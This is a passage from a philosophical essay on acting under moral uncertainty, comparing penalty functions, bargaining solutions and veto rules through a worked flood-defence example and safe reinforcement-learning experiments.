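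The main alternative was a thresholded rule, which brings the safety objective up to a set level before optimising performance, much as a veto with a cut-off removes options before the council compares the rest. The agents learned in four small grid worlds over 5,000 attempts, and the team repeated each experiment 100 times.

In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and must deliver two. It can carry two at once, but then has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square, and a dropped bottle breaks. In UnbreakableBottles, it can pick the bottle up again. In Doors, the agent can take a shortcut by opening doors, which it should close behind it. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the quickest push leaves the box stuck in a corner. The figures below are average scores during learning, which combine performance with heavy deductions for damage.

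| Grid world | Exponential-logarithmic | Plain sum | Thresholded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 28.76 | 27.09 |
| Doors | 4.38 | −0.47 | 3.87 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | −14.97 | 10.76 |

The exponential-logarithmic function beat the thresholded rule in three of the four worlds, by the widest margin in BreakableBottles. There the thresholded agent was slow to learn the delivery task while it was still learning to be safe, whereas the exponential-logarithmic agent made progress on both objectives throughout. In Sokoban, the exponential-logarithmic function did far worse than the thresholded rule, largely because of the scale of the safety rewards. Multiplying them by ten raised its score to 10.92. Where damage was reversible, as in UnbreakableBottles, the plain sum did slightly better than either.

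After training, the best new function and the thresholded rule performed almost equally well, so the new function's advantage was that it made fewer mistakes during training. A further test suggests that this advantage came from the function's gradualness. When Smith and colleagues rounded the safety values in BreakableBottles to whole numbers before applying the function, its score fell to 4.08. Rounding to the nearest hundred reduced it to 1.39.

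These results support the practical claim that an agent can avoid serious losses without a fixed threshold and without freezing. They offer little evidence on how to weigh moral theories, because the measure of success was itself a weighted sum, with weights the team describes as arbitrary, and nobody has an independent measure of success for the council's decision about the dam.

### Penalising steps or totals

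The team also tried transforming each reward as it arrived, instead of the agent's estimate of total future reward, but the results were worse. The exponential-logarithmic function lost its lead in BreakableBottles and fell well behind the thresholded rule in Doors. Transforming individual rewards makes an agent respond much more to an occasional large loss than to a steady run of small ones.

The council faces the same choice. Suppose the relocation goes ahead street by street in nine stages, each with a ninth of P's scores. Each stage then scores about 1.11 under Welfare, 0.11 under Priority and −1 under Liberty. Its total under the squared penalty is 0.36, so a council that compares each stage with a pause scoring 0 approves all nine. But under the same penalty, the whole plan totals −14.

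The remedy is to apply the penalty to the running total. The second street takes the harm under Liberty from 1 to 2 and its square from 1 to 4. Weighted by credence, that increase is a loss of 0.72, which exceeds the gain of 0.60 under the other two theories, so the council stops after the first street. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) likewise recommend that artificial agents apply a non-linear function to accumulated returns and not to the reward at each step. The council must still decide which acts belong to the same total. The nine stages of a relocation clearly do, but it is less clear whether last year's road scheme belongs with them.

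### More recent work on agents

Pihlakas (2024) extends the idea in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, arguing that an agent should treat many safety objectives as soft constraints. The agent could trade these away up to a point, but their weight would grow exponentially as the violation got worse. The paper provides test environments in which agents must, for instance, find both food and water while also collecting gold, and plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another.

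*AETDICE* (2026) combines a gradual penalty with a firm limit. In one example, a simulated walking robot collapsed when trained on a measure of efficiency alone. Adding a safety term of the form log(x − T) prevented the collapse. Here x is the robot's safety return and T is a threshold that someone has to choose, in this case 80% of the highest achievable value. The logarithm falls without limit as x approaches T, so the penalty is mild when x is far above T and becomes an absolute veto at T.

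*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) applies similar functions to language models, drawing on the Inada conditions from economics. Under these conditions, the first piece of bread is worth an enormous amount to a starving person, and each further piece is worth less.

Giving an agent the right scores does not guarantee that it will act on them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to allocate up to ten units per step between two objectives. Both objectives had diminishing returns, and the models saw a separate penalty for imbalance. Each model played ten runs of 100 steps. Both tended to begin sensibly and then put everything into one objective. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first objective from the eleventh step on and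 finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training with functions that penalise losses more steeply might help, but they did not test this. Both models are now old, and the paper gives examples of failures but not their frequency. The finding is about how well those models followed a rule, so it is not evidence against the rule itself.

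Another way to favour the lowest scores is the generalised Gini function, described by Vamplew and colleagues. It sorts the scores that different people give an option from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With invented weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Q would score 0.5 and P would score −4.1. This version leaves out credence, which the council would have to add. Vamplew and colleagues also note that most current methods work efficiently only with a few objectives, typically two to four, which is enough for the council's three theories but not for someone who takes dozens seriously.

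### Where zero lies

The ranking of options by plain average does not depend on where zero is set. Adding 9 to every score under Liberty would raise every option's average by 2.16, and P would still win. Under the squared penalty, the same change would remove the penalty under Liberty. P would then have 5.44 and Q 5.00, even though the order of the options under Liberty and the distances between them would be the same as before.

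The council therefore has to say what a score of zero means. The next table applies the squared penalty under different definitions of zero, using each definition for all three theories.

| What counts as zero | P | Q | R | S | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original zero | −14.00 | **2.84** | −11.40 | −20.40 | −4.24 |
| Leaving things as they are | −12.24 | **4.60** | −6.52 | −6.40 | 0.00 |
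| The theory's best option | −89.52 | **−45.64** | −141.88 | −167.68 | −123.36 |
| The theory's worst option | **9.52** | 9.08 | 5.16 | 4.32 | 4.48 |

Q wins under three of the four choices of zero point. If zero is set at the worst option, no score is negative, so the penalty never applies and the dam wins by 0.44, as it does under the plain average. The choice of Q is therefore fairly robust here, but the rest of the ranking changes a good deal. For example, R comes third with the original zero and fourth when zero is the status quo.

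Some theories have a natural zero. Under Liberty, it could be an act that coerces nobody and takes nothing from anyone. Welfare's is harder to find, since how much good an act does depends on what one compares it with. Smith and colleagues partly solve this problem in another of their functions, which squares only violations of safety objectives, where the natural zero is no violation. Performance objectives stay linear, so it doesn't matter where their zero is set.

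If the council squares only the negative scores under Liberty, Q still wins with 2.84, and P still has −14.00. But S rises from −20.40 to −1.92, because its −6 under Welfare and −4 under Priority are no longer squared. The rule would give special protection to theories that consist of prohibitions but not to theories concerned with how people fare. Someone who thinks letting a town flood can be as grave as evicting its residents has no reason to accept this difference.

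Pihlakas acknowledges related problems in *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*. An agent with a badly chosen target for one objective may neglect that objective, or damage the others while pursuing an unachievable target. Exponential penalties may also dominate everything else if scores on ordinary performance goals fall far below zero, and an agent with many goals may become paralysed. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a human for help when the penalty rules out the action with the highest plain sum and no other workable plan remains. The council would not need to ask for help, because it has Q.

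### What Harsanyi's theorem rules out

A more basic objection comes from a theorem about individuals and society that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It also applies to theories and a decision-maker. Suppose that each theory ranks gambles by their expected scores, that the decision-maker's ranking of gambles also follows expected utility theory, and that the decision-maker considers two gambles equally good whenever all the theories do. Then the decision-maker must rank options by a weighted sum of the theories' scores.

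A coin toss between two options shows why. Under each theory, the toss scores halfway between the two options. The decision-maker's own value for the toss depends only on those scores, and it must also lie halfway between their values for the two options. A function that always satisfies this must be linear, which rules out a superlinear penalty. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, but anyone who uses such a penalty must give up one of its assumptions.

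Suppose an untested flood barrier has a 50% chance of scoring +3 under all three theories and a 50% chance of scoring −2 under all three. Its expected score is +0.5 under each theory, so all three rank it above building nothing, which scores 0. With the squared penalty, its score is (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5, so the council builds nothing.

The example does not depend on moral uncertainty. A council with 100% credence in Welfare would be certain that the correct moral theory recommends the barrier, and would still reject it.

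The council could avoid this by working out each theory's expected score first and applying the penalty afterwards. The barrier then has a total of +0.5 and goes ahead. Economists have used the same two-step procedure for people who are unsure which probabilities to believe, notably in a 2005 model by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji. But the procedure gives up a different assumption. Suppose a person has 50% credence in each of two theories. One option scores +4 under the first theory and −3 under the second, and another scores the reverse. Each has a total of (4 − 9)/2 = −2.5, so the person would rather do nothing than choose either. A coin toss between the two has an expected score of +0.5 under both theories, so the person would rather toss the coin than do nothing, even though they will want to back out however it lands.

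### The prioritarian reply

Some philosophers accept a very similar drawback when the voters are people. Prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit made prominent in the 1990s, is the view that Priority represents in the flood example. Prioritarians transform each person's well-being with a function that rises more and more slowly, then add up the results. Many apply this function to how people actually end up, so they may reject a gamble that is in everyone's interest in advance because it could leave people very badly off. They reject Harsanyi's condition about unanimous expectations because they think what matters in the end is how people's lives go.

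Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that this gives the wrong answer when only one person is affected. If a gamble is in that person's interest and nobody else has a claim, they see nothing wrong with choosing it on the person's behalf. The council that is certain of Welfare is in much the same position.

The analogy is also incomplete because a theory has no welfare of its own, so a defender of the penalty has to appeal to the decision-maker's concern to avoid grave wrongdoing. A critic will answer that the plain average already gives graver wrongs more weight, and that squaring the scores counts their severity twice. The defender can reply that knowing how wrong an act would be doesn't settle how cautious to be about the risk of doing it, just as an investor who knows exactly how much she might lose still has to decide how much risk to take.

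Another reply is that a theory's scores could measure how wrong acts are without implying that the theory ranks gambles by their average score. Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a similar point about Harsanyi's theorem, arguing that its numbers represent people's preferences among gambles and need not measure their well-being. If a theory's scores work this way, the theory might itself condemn the untested barrier, and the theories in the example would no longer be unanimous. This helps only with theories that are cautious about risk. A form of Welfare that recommends maximising the expected amount of good would still favour the barrier.

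Defenders can also limit this drawback by choosing a mild penalty. In the exponential family, the council prefers Q to P once λ is above about 0.016, but it rejects the barrier only if λ is above about 0.16. With λ = 0.02, it would choose the buy-outs and still build the barrier. A gamble with the same five-point gap between its outcomes would need an expected score of only about 0.06 to go ahead. Such a mild penalty is enough here because P led Q by only 0.44 without it. If the dam did much more good, protecting the families would require a larger λ, and the council would turn down more gambles that every theory recommends.

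## The case for bargaining and lotteries

A veto or a penalty protects Liberty through a rule about low scores. Under bargaining, the council imagines a representative for each theory, works out what deal they would strike, and carries it out. This protects Liberty because each representative has some leverage, such as a chance of deciding the matter alone, which the others would rather not risk. The council doesn't have to choose a cut-off for intolerable scores or a steepness for the penalty, but it does have to specify what would happen if the talks failed.

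### Negotiating under the threat of a lottery

In a moral parliament of a hundred delegates, Welfare would have 52. Under plurality voting, its delegates could pass P, the compulsory relocation, without negotiating with the others. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest proportional chances voting. The delegates negotiate, then each votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

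If the delegates all vote for their favourites, P has a 52% chance, while R (the compulsory levy) and S (the abolition of compulsory purchase) have 24% each. Under Welfare, this lottery is worth

0.52 × 10 + 0.24 × (−3) + 0.24 × (−6) = 3.04.

The lottery is worth 1.48 under Priority and −3.96 under Liberty. Q, the voluntary buy-outs, scores 5 under Welfare, 2 under Priority and −1 under Liberty, and is the only single option that beats the lottery under all three theories. Welfare's delegates have a majority, but they settle for Q because they believe they have a 48% chance of ending up with R or S.

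The deal has to be binding. Once the others have promised to vote for Q, Priority's delegates could raise their expected score from 2 to 3.44 by voting for R. Welfare's delegates could raise theirs from 5 to 7.6 by going back to P, and Liberty's could raise theirs from −1 to 1.4 by going back to S. If everyone did this, they would be back to the lottery. Human politicians may struggle to enforce such promises, but someone who only imagines the delegates can assume they keep them.

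Newberry and Ord's delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery would decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord avoid an actual lottery because it might select an option that almost everybody rejects. Delegates in a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord stipulate that their imaginary delegates do not.

The protection therefore depends on finding a compromise. If the council had to choose only between P and Q, Welfare's delegates would expect a score of 7.6 from the lottery. Any move towards Q would lower that score, so they would refuse a deal, and P would win by 52 votes to 48. Adding R and S, which have little support, changes the decision from P to Q because it gives Welfare's delegates something to fear. The parliament's decision, like those of the Borda rule and the veto core, can depend on which options are listed.

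Newberry and Ord themselves consider it a major theoretical defect that the parliament can give intransitive verdicts. Majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did with the manager's three job candidates, where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If the manager started with A and could pay a small fee for each swap, the parliament would approve swapping A for C, C for B, and B for A. He would end up with A again, having paid three fees. Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting intransitivity.

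### The Nash bargaining solution

Newberry and Ord leave it to judgement how the delegates' talks would end. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formula instead, based on one that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 for bargaining between people. The parties may agree on a single option or on a lottery over several. For each possible agreement x, the decision-maker calculates

(s₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (s₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × …

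and chooses the agreement with the highest result. Here p₁ is the credence in the first theory, s₁(x) is the expected score of the agreement under that theory, and d₁ is the theory's score for the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the talks fail. Each bracket is therefore a gain from agreeing. No gain may be negative, so a theory's representative can refuse anything that scores below the disagreement point.

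Multiplying the gains favours sharing them evenly. If two theories have equal credence, gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6, because 16 is more than 12. Nash's original formula had no credences in it. He proved that it is the only one that meets four conditions:

- No other agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Rescaling one party's scores makes no difference.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
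- Removing an option that would not have won makes no difference, provided that the disagreement point stays the same.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add the credences because theories, unlike Nash's bargainers, do not all count equally.

Multiplying every score under Liberty by ten would multiply every agreement's result by the same number and leave their ranking unchanged, so the council does not need to know whether a −6 under Priority is as bad as a −6 under Liberty. Splitting a theory into identical copies does not change its influence either. Three copies of Liberty with 8% credence each would have the same effect as one with 24%, because the exponents add up. The drawback of ignoring scale is that a theory on which the decision is trivial has as much influence as an equally credible theory on which it is momentous.

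### What happens if the talks fail

The formula gives no answer until someone chooses a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no fact of the matter about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so they look for a point that leads to sensible results. They consider three main candidates, with the following effects in the flood example:

| If the talks fail | Scores under Welfare, Priority, Liberty | Single options better under all three | What the formula chooses |
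|---|---|---|---|
| Things stay as they are (N) | −2, −3, 0 | None | 76% Q, 24% S |
| Every theory gets its worst score | −6, −4, −9 | Q, R and N | Q |
| A lottery weighted by credence decides | 3.04, 1.48, −3.96 | Q | 92% Q, 6% P, 2% R |

If N is the disagreement point, Liberty's representative can refuse Q, which scores −1 under Liberty while N scores 0. Every other option is also worse than N under at least one theory, so a council that refuses to use lotteries has to leave things as they are. Every representative would accept a lottery with an 85% chance of Q and a 15% chance of S, which yields gains over N of 5.35, 4.10 and 0.50. The formula raises the chance of S, Liberty's favourite option, to about 24%. A very mild objection to Q is enough to produce this result, even though S has the lowest expected choiceworthiness of the five options.

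With every theory's worst score as the disagreement point, Q wins outright, even when lotteries are available. Among the single options, its result is 8.8, compared with 4.2 for R and 3.5 for N. P and S each get zero, because P is the worst option under Liberty and S is the worst under the other two theories. Any theory, however low its credence, thus has a veto over its worst option when the council considers only single options. Lotteries remove most of this power. If Liberty had 1% credence and the other two kept their proportions, the formula would give the dam a chance of more than 93%.

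This disagreement point also changes when the list of options changes. Suppose someone again proposes demolishing the entire town, this time with a score of −100 under all three theories. Every theory's worst score is now −100. The gains from P become 110, 101 and 91, those from Q become 105, 102 and 99, and P narrowly wins. As the disagreement point falls, the gains differ less in proportion, and the formula comes closer to the plain average. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by ignoring options that are worse than some alternative under every theory.

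### Why its authors had doubts

Greaves's talk slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, take the lottery as the disagreement point and consider a person who has 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. If they maximized expected choiceworthiness, they would probably refrain. But with only two options and opposed theories, there is nothing to trade, and the formula gives a 90% probability of eating meat, however serious the possible wrong.

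Greaves also points out that the formula gives almost no guidance if the person has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. The gain under that theory is always zero, so the result is zero for every agreement. She takes this as a sign that theories differ importantly from bargainers. In real negotiations, a party with nothing at stake could stay out, and the council could likewise leave out a theory that ranks all outcomes equally.

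The formula also has a problem with lotteries. The logarithm of its result is the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, so it works like the two-step procedure from the previous section, which is cautious only about each theory's expected score. It therefore has the same odd consequence. With N as the disagreement point, Q and S are each unacceptable to somebody, but a lottery between them is acceptable to everyone. If the draw then picks S, the representatives of Welfare and Priority will want to back out.

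Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this point with a donor, James, who is torn between charities for poor people and charities for animals. Many people in his position are strongly inclined to split the money. The formula can recommend a split in proportion to credence even if every extra dollar does the same amount of good. Expected choiceworthiness can do so only by treating every split as equally good. But the formula rates a 60–40 split no higher than a gamble that gives one charity a 60% chance of getting everything and the other a 40% chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy to gamble it, so the formula does not capture what attracts those people to splitting.

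In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. That version rescales each theory's scores to the same spread before averaging them, so, like bargaining, it doesn't assume that the theories share a common scale. In the 2024 journal version, they call it an open question which of the two is better. The choice between them makes a difference to Liberty. If the council divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation and then averages, P beats Q by about 0.59 to 0.52, whereas none of the bargains in the table gives P more than a 6% chance.

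### A marketplace of theories

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) are more optimistic in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Their Moral Marketplace Theory gives each moral theory's representative a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. Plant (2022) explored the same idea earlier in *Wheeling and dealing*, and it resembles Lloyd's property rights approach. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. The disagreement point is the outcome if they make no contract and each spends their own share. Ownership of the shares determines this point, so nobody has to choose it for the sake of its results.

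In a case called Torn Up, Jane plans to give away her fortune and is torn between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good if spent on deworming, and 40% in one on which the reverse is true. The two theories' representatives have nothing to trade, so under bargaining Jane splits the money 60–40. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would mean giving all of it to deworming, because when weighted by credence, the gain from moving a dollar there on the first theory is greater than the loss on the second.

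A strictly proportional split can be wasteful, and Kaczmarek and colleagues use a case called Procreation to show how contracts help. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create anyone. If half of her money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, the effects cancel out. Both theories also see some value in malaria nets, but each representative would rather fund their own cause whatever the other does. Let f, c and m be the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. The scores are then 10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m, and their product is

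9m² − 100(f − c)².

This is highest when m = 1, so the two representatives agree to spend everything on malaria nets. Each gets a score of 3 instead of 0.

The marketplace also makes morality less demanding. In Nets or Wheels, George could use his car savings to save a child's life. He mostly believes common-sense morality, which makes giving optional, but has some credence in Peter Singer's view that it is required. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that even 10% credence in Singer's view makes giving the appropriate choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues would let George give only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view, because the representative of common-sense morality has no reason to accept or refuse a larger donation. Giving only a tenth is hard to reconcile with Nash's first condition, because giving everything is better on one theory and no worse on the other.

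### Choices that nobody can divide

The council cannot build 52% of a dam, so for such choices Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the shares of money with lottery tickets. Each representative's chance of deciding the matter equals the credence in their theory, and the representatives can agree beforehand on what the winner will do. In the flood example, the disagreement point is the same lottery over P, R and S as before. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula, without credences as exponents, which gives chances of about 95% for Q and 5% for R.

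They consider the difference between the two formulas unimportant for their purposes, but it makes the result depend again on how theories are counted. If the council divided Liberty into three identical theories with 8% each, Liberty would appear three times in the product instead of once. The chance of R, which scores −6 under Liberty, would fall from about 5% to about 2%. Q would remain the most likely result, but in a closer case the number of copies could change the decision.

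Kaczmarek and colleagues' case for using tickets is Mining Safari, in which ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither leaves six giraffes and twelve canaries alive. The decision-maker is evenly split between Singer's utilitarianism, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's view, taken here to value a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. Singer's representative would save the canaries and Kagan's would save the giraffes. A coin toss between these plans is worth 15 to Singer's representative and 7.5 to Kagan's. Kaczmarek and colleagues value blocking neither shaft at 16 and 8, so both representatives agree to block neither.

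The survivors in the case actually add up to 18 and 9, not 16 and 8. The correction doesn't change the bargain, but it weakens the contrast with expected choiceworthiness. With 16 and 8, the plain average favors saving the canaries, by 12.5 to 12. With 18 and 9, it favors blocking neither shaft, as the bargain does.

Sometimes the representatives have no deal to make. In the three philosophers' version of the trolley problem, a person could save two strangers by pushing a man, George, in front of a trolley, and has 10% credence that this is right and 90% that it violates his rights. If the person chose by a lottery weighted by credence, they would push George one time in ten. One of the philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so the three offer an alternative. The representatives still bargain over the lottery, but the person then takes the option most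 likely to win, which here is not pushing George.

Like Newberry and Ord's return to plurality voting, the alternative protects a minority only when its representative can negotiate a compromise. If P and Q were the only options, the council would choose P because it had the larger chance, 52%. If the lottery were actually held, Liberty would keep a 48% chance of avoiding the forced relocation because Priority supports Q, but whether the families kept their homes would depend on a draw.

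### Deciding one thing at a time

Bargaining works best when there are several things to trade, so the result can depend on how a person divides up their decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality. Her four possible combinations have these scores:

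| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the two decisions separately, there is nothing to trade in either, and the formula gives a coin toss for each. Her expected score is then 0 under both theories, with a one-in-four chance of the combination that scores −9 under both. If she treats them as a single decision, she can follow each theory on the question that matters more under it, and she gets 9 under both.

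Newberry and Ord's parliament faces the same dilemma. If it makes narrow decisions one at a time, the delegates cannot concede a minor matter in return for a major one, and the person may end up with a series of choices that is worse under every theory than another available series. Bargaining once over every choice in a lifetime would solve this but would be far too complicated. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any stopping point short of a whole life looks arbitrary, and they count this against bargaining.

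Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans they are able to decide on now. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, but Jenny can easily settle both of her questions together, so she should let the two people die and spend the money on extinction risk. This gives the right answer in her case, but it also means that two people with the same credences and the same choices could have to act differently because one can plan further ahead. And if Jenny had learned about the million dollars only after making the first decision, no plan could have included both, and the first would still have been decided by a coin toss.

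## How vetoes block every option as theories multiply

Absolute vetoes can leave the council with nothing it may do, whereas bargaining, penalties and veto budgets always leave at least one option. In the flood example, eight of the fifteen scores are negative, and a veto for each of them rules out even Q (the voluntary buy-outs) and N (leaving things as they are). The scores are invented, but with enough theories almost any scores would have the same effect, unless the theories largely agree or the council restricts what they can veto.

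### The chance that something survives

Suppose each of n theories forbids any given option with probability q, independently of the other theories and options. An option gets past one theory with probability 1 − q and past all of them with probability (1 − q)^n, so it falls with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. For all m options to fall, this has to happen m times. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

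1 − (1 − (1 − q)^n)^m.

With ten options, the formula gives these chances:

| Theories | q = 5% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 74% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 68% | 1% |
| 20 | 99% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 30 | 91% | 1% | under 0.1% |

In the flood example, q is 8/15, or about 53%. With three theories and five options, the chance that at least one option survives is then 41%, so the council's deadlock is unsurprising.

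Adding options raises the chance that at least one survives, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of theories. If q is 20%, an even chance that at least one option survives requires seven options with ten theories, 60 with twenty and 560 with thirty. Each extra theory raises the number needed by about a quarter. New options also tend to resemble old ones. Three routes for the dam are hardly better than one, because all three involve moving families by force.

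### Theories that agree and theories that clash

The assumption that theories veto options independently is doubtful. If thirty theories fall into three families, and the members of each family always veto the same options, the thirty block no more options than three theories would, and at least one option survives 99.9% of the time.

Much less agreement than this is usually enough for an option to escape a veto. Suppose that for one option in five, on average, all thirty theories give the same verdict, which is favourable 80% of the time, and that they judge the other options independently of one another. The chance that at least one of ten options escapes a veto rises from 1% to 83%. It stays above 82.5% however many theories the council adds.

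Barrett and Schmidt argue that agreement is likely where the most is at stake, because something very bad is usually bad for several reasons, so people with different moral views will tend to recognise it. They say no reasonable person rejects the laws that prevent widespread carnage. But this argument fails in cases like the meat tax, where people disagree about who counts morally at all.

Theories can also clash more often than chance would predict. Two theories that each forbid exactly what the other allows will together block every option, however long the list. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of forbidding any given option, at least one option from a list of ten would survive 94% of the time. A council with thirty variants of one outlook may therefore be less likely to be paralysed than one with two opposed outlooks.

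### Mistaken objections

Vetoes can also remove good options by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) starts with the opposite case, in which anyone can act alone. In its example, a group of scientists has accidentally created a dangerous virus and must decide whether to publish. Most think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Even if everyone judges honestly and without bias, the chance that someone overestimates the benefits rises with the number of people who can act alone.

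When everyone has a veto, one person who is too pessimistic can block an option, just as one person who is too optimistic can impose it when anyone may act alone. Bostrom and colleagues call the two cases "formally equivalent", with the sign reversed. One of their examples is a Norse myth in which the god Baldr may leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay.

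If each of N veto-holders wrongly objects to a good option with probability p, independently of the others, the option passes with probability (1 − p)^N. With p = 5%, it passes 60% of the time when there are ten veto-holders and 36% when there are twenty.

The error rate depends on how good the option is. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A proposal with a true value of 1 looks harmful to any one person 16% of the time. Four people with vetoes would block it about half the time, and ten would block it 82% of the time.

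One remedy is to require more than one objection. If it takes two objections to block an option, and each person independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, a good option gets past ten people 91% of the time and past twenty 74% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues find that a majority vote comes close to the best achievable result in their model with five people.

Another remedy is to keep the vetoes but ask holders to use them more cautiously. A veto makes a difference only if everybody else approves, so its holder should ask how good the proposal is likely to be given that approval. In one worked example, a person who could act alone should do so only if she estimates the action's value at above 0.54 when one other person has the same power, and above 1 when three others do. By symmetry, a veto-holder should object only if her estimate is below −0.54 when there is one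 other veto-holder, and below −1 when there are three.

These remedies suit people better than moral theories. A theory's verdicts do not change when other theories disagree, and its errors are not random. Rival theories cannot all be true, so most of the council's theories are probably false, and a false theory may condemn harmless acts far more than 5% of the time. But the only theory that condemns an act may be the true one, and a rule requiring a second objection would ignore it. Bostrom and colleagues face a similar worry about people. Their principle seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, since most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. They reply that lone action may look better in hindsight than it was, because people remember its successes more than its failures.

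### How Arrow's conditions lead to vetoes

A council might hope to avoid all this by choosing a rule that doesn't mention vetoes. But vetoes can follow from conditions that look harmless. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into a collective ranking, and imposed four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
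- If everyone ranks x above y, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- The collective ranking is complete, so it covers every pair, and transitive, so if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Arrow proved that any such rule has a dictator, a member whose every strict preference becomes the group's. My Favourite Theory has this structure when the group's members are moral theories.

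The fourth condition is the natural one to relax. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014), which contains a theorem from 1969, applies transitivity only to strict preferences and not to ties. The result is what Gibbard calls a "liberum veto oligarchy" instead of a dictator. The name comes from the right of a single deputy to stop the old Polish parliament. The oligarchy's members get their way when they agree, but if they disagree about two options, the result is a tie. *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark, 1984) keeps transitivity but drops completeness, and an oligarchy appears again. The only difference is that a disagreement leaves the two options unranked instead of tied.

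The proof starts with the smallest group that gets its way whenever its members agree. Such a group must exist, because everyone together gets their way when they all agree. Suppose one member, Ann, ranks x above y, while all the others in the group rank y above x. Could the collective ranking put y above x?

The answer can't depend on where people rank a third option, w, so suppose everyone in the group puts x above w. Ann and everyone outside the group put w above y, while the rest of the group put y above w. Because the whole group puts x above w, the collective ranking does too. If it also put y above x, transitivity would put y above w. But then the rest of the group would have prevailed over Ann and all the outsiders. Weymark shows that a group that can do this for one pair can do it for every pair, so a smaller group would always get its way, which contradicts the starting assumption.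 Ann can therefore stop the collective ranking from putting y above x.

If the rule must also treat everyone alike, the oligarchy includes everyone, so everyone has a veto. In the flood example, at least two theories disagree about each of the ten pairs of options, so an oligarchy of all three theories ranks no pairs. An oligarchy of Welfare and Liberty ranks two pairs, placing Q and N each above R, the compulsory levy. Welfare alone ranks all ten. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between spreading power widely and ranking many pairs. The trade-off soon becomes severe as the number of theories grows. If theories rank options at random, three of them agree about a given pair 25% of the time, and ten agree about 0.2% of the time.

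These vetoes apply to comparisons between options, not to the options themselves. As Weymark points out, any finite list must contain at least one option that no other outranks, so the vetoes can't rule out everything. In the flood example they rule out nothing. Giving everyone this kind of veto therefore leaves the council without guidance and doesn't protect the families, because the council may still choose P, the compulsory relocation for the dam.

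The council can escape the theorems by using more information than rankings, as expected choiceworthiness does, or by violating Arrow's third condition, as the Borda rule does. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, calls the oligarchy "vastly unsatisfactory". He traces Arrow's problem mainly to combining the third condition with the demand that one fixed ranking govern every choice, whichever options are available. The proportional veto core gives up the fixed ranking. This lets it offer limited vetoes and still reach a decision, but it also means that adding versions of the dam could bring the dam back.

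### Sen's paradox of rights

Two people with very limited rights can be enough to rule out every option. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. A liberal society would let each person settle at least some private matters, whatever others want. Sen proved that even these limited rights can conflict with the principle that if everyone prefers x to y, society should too.

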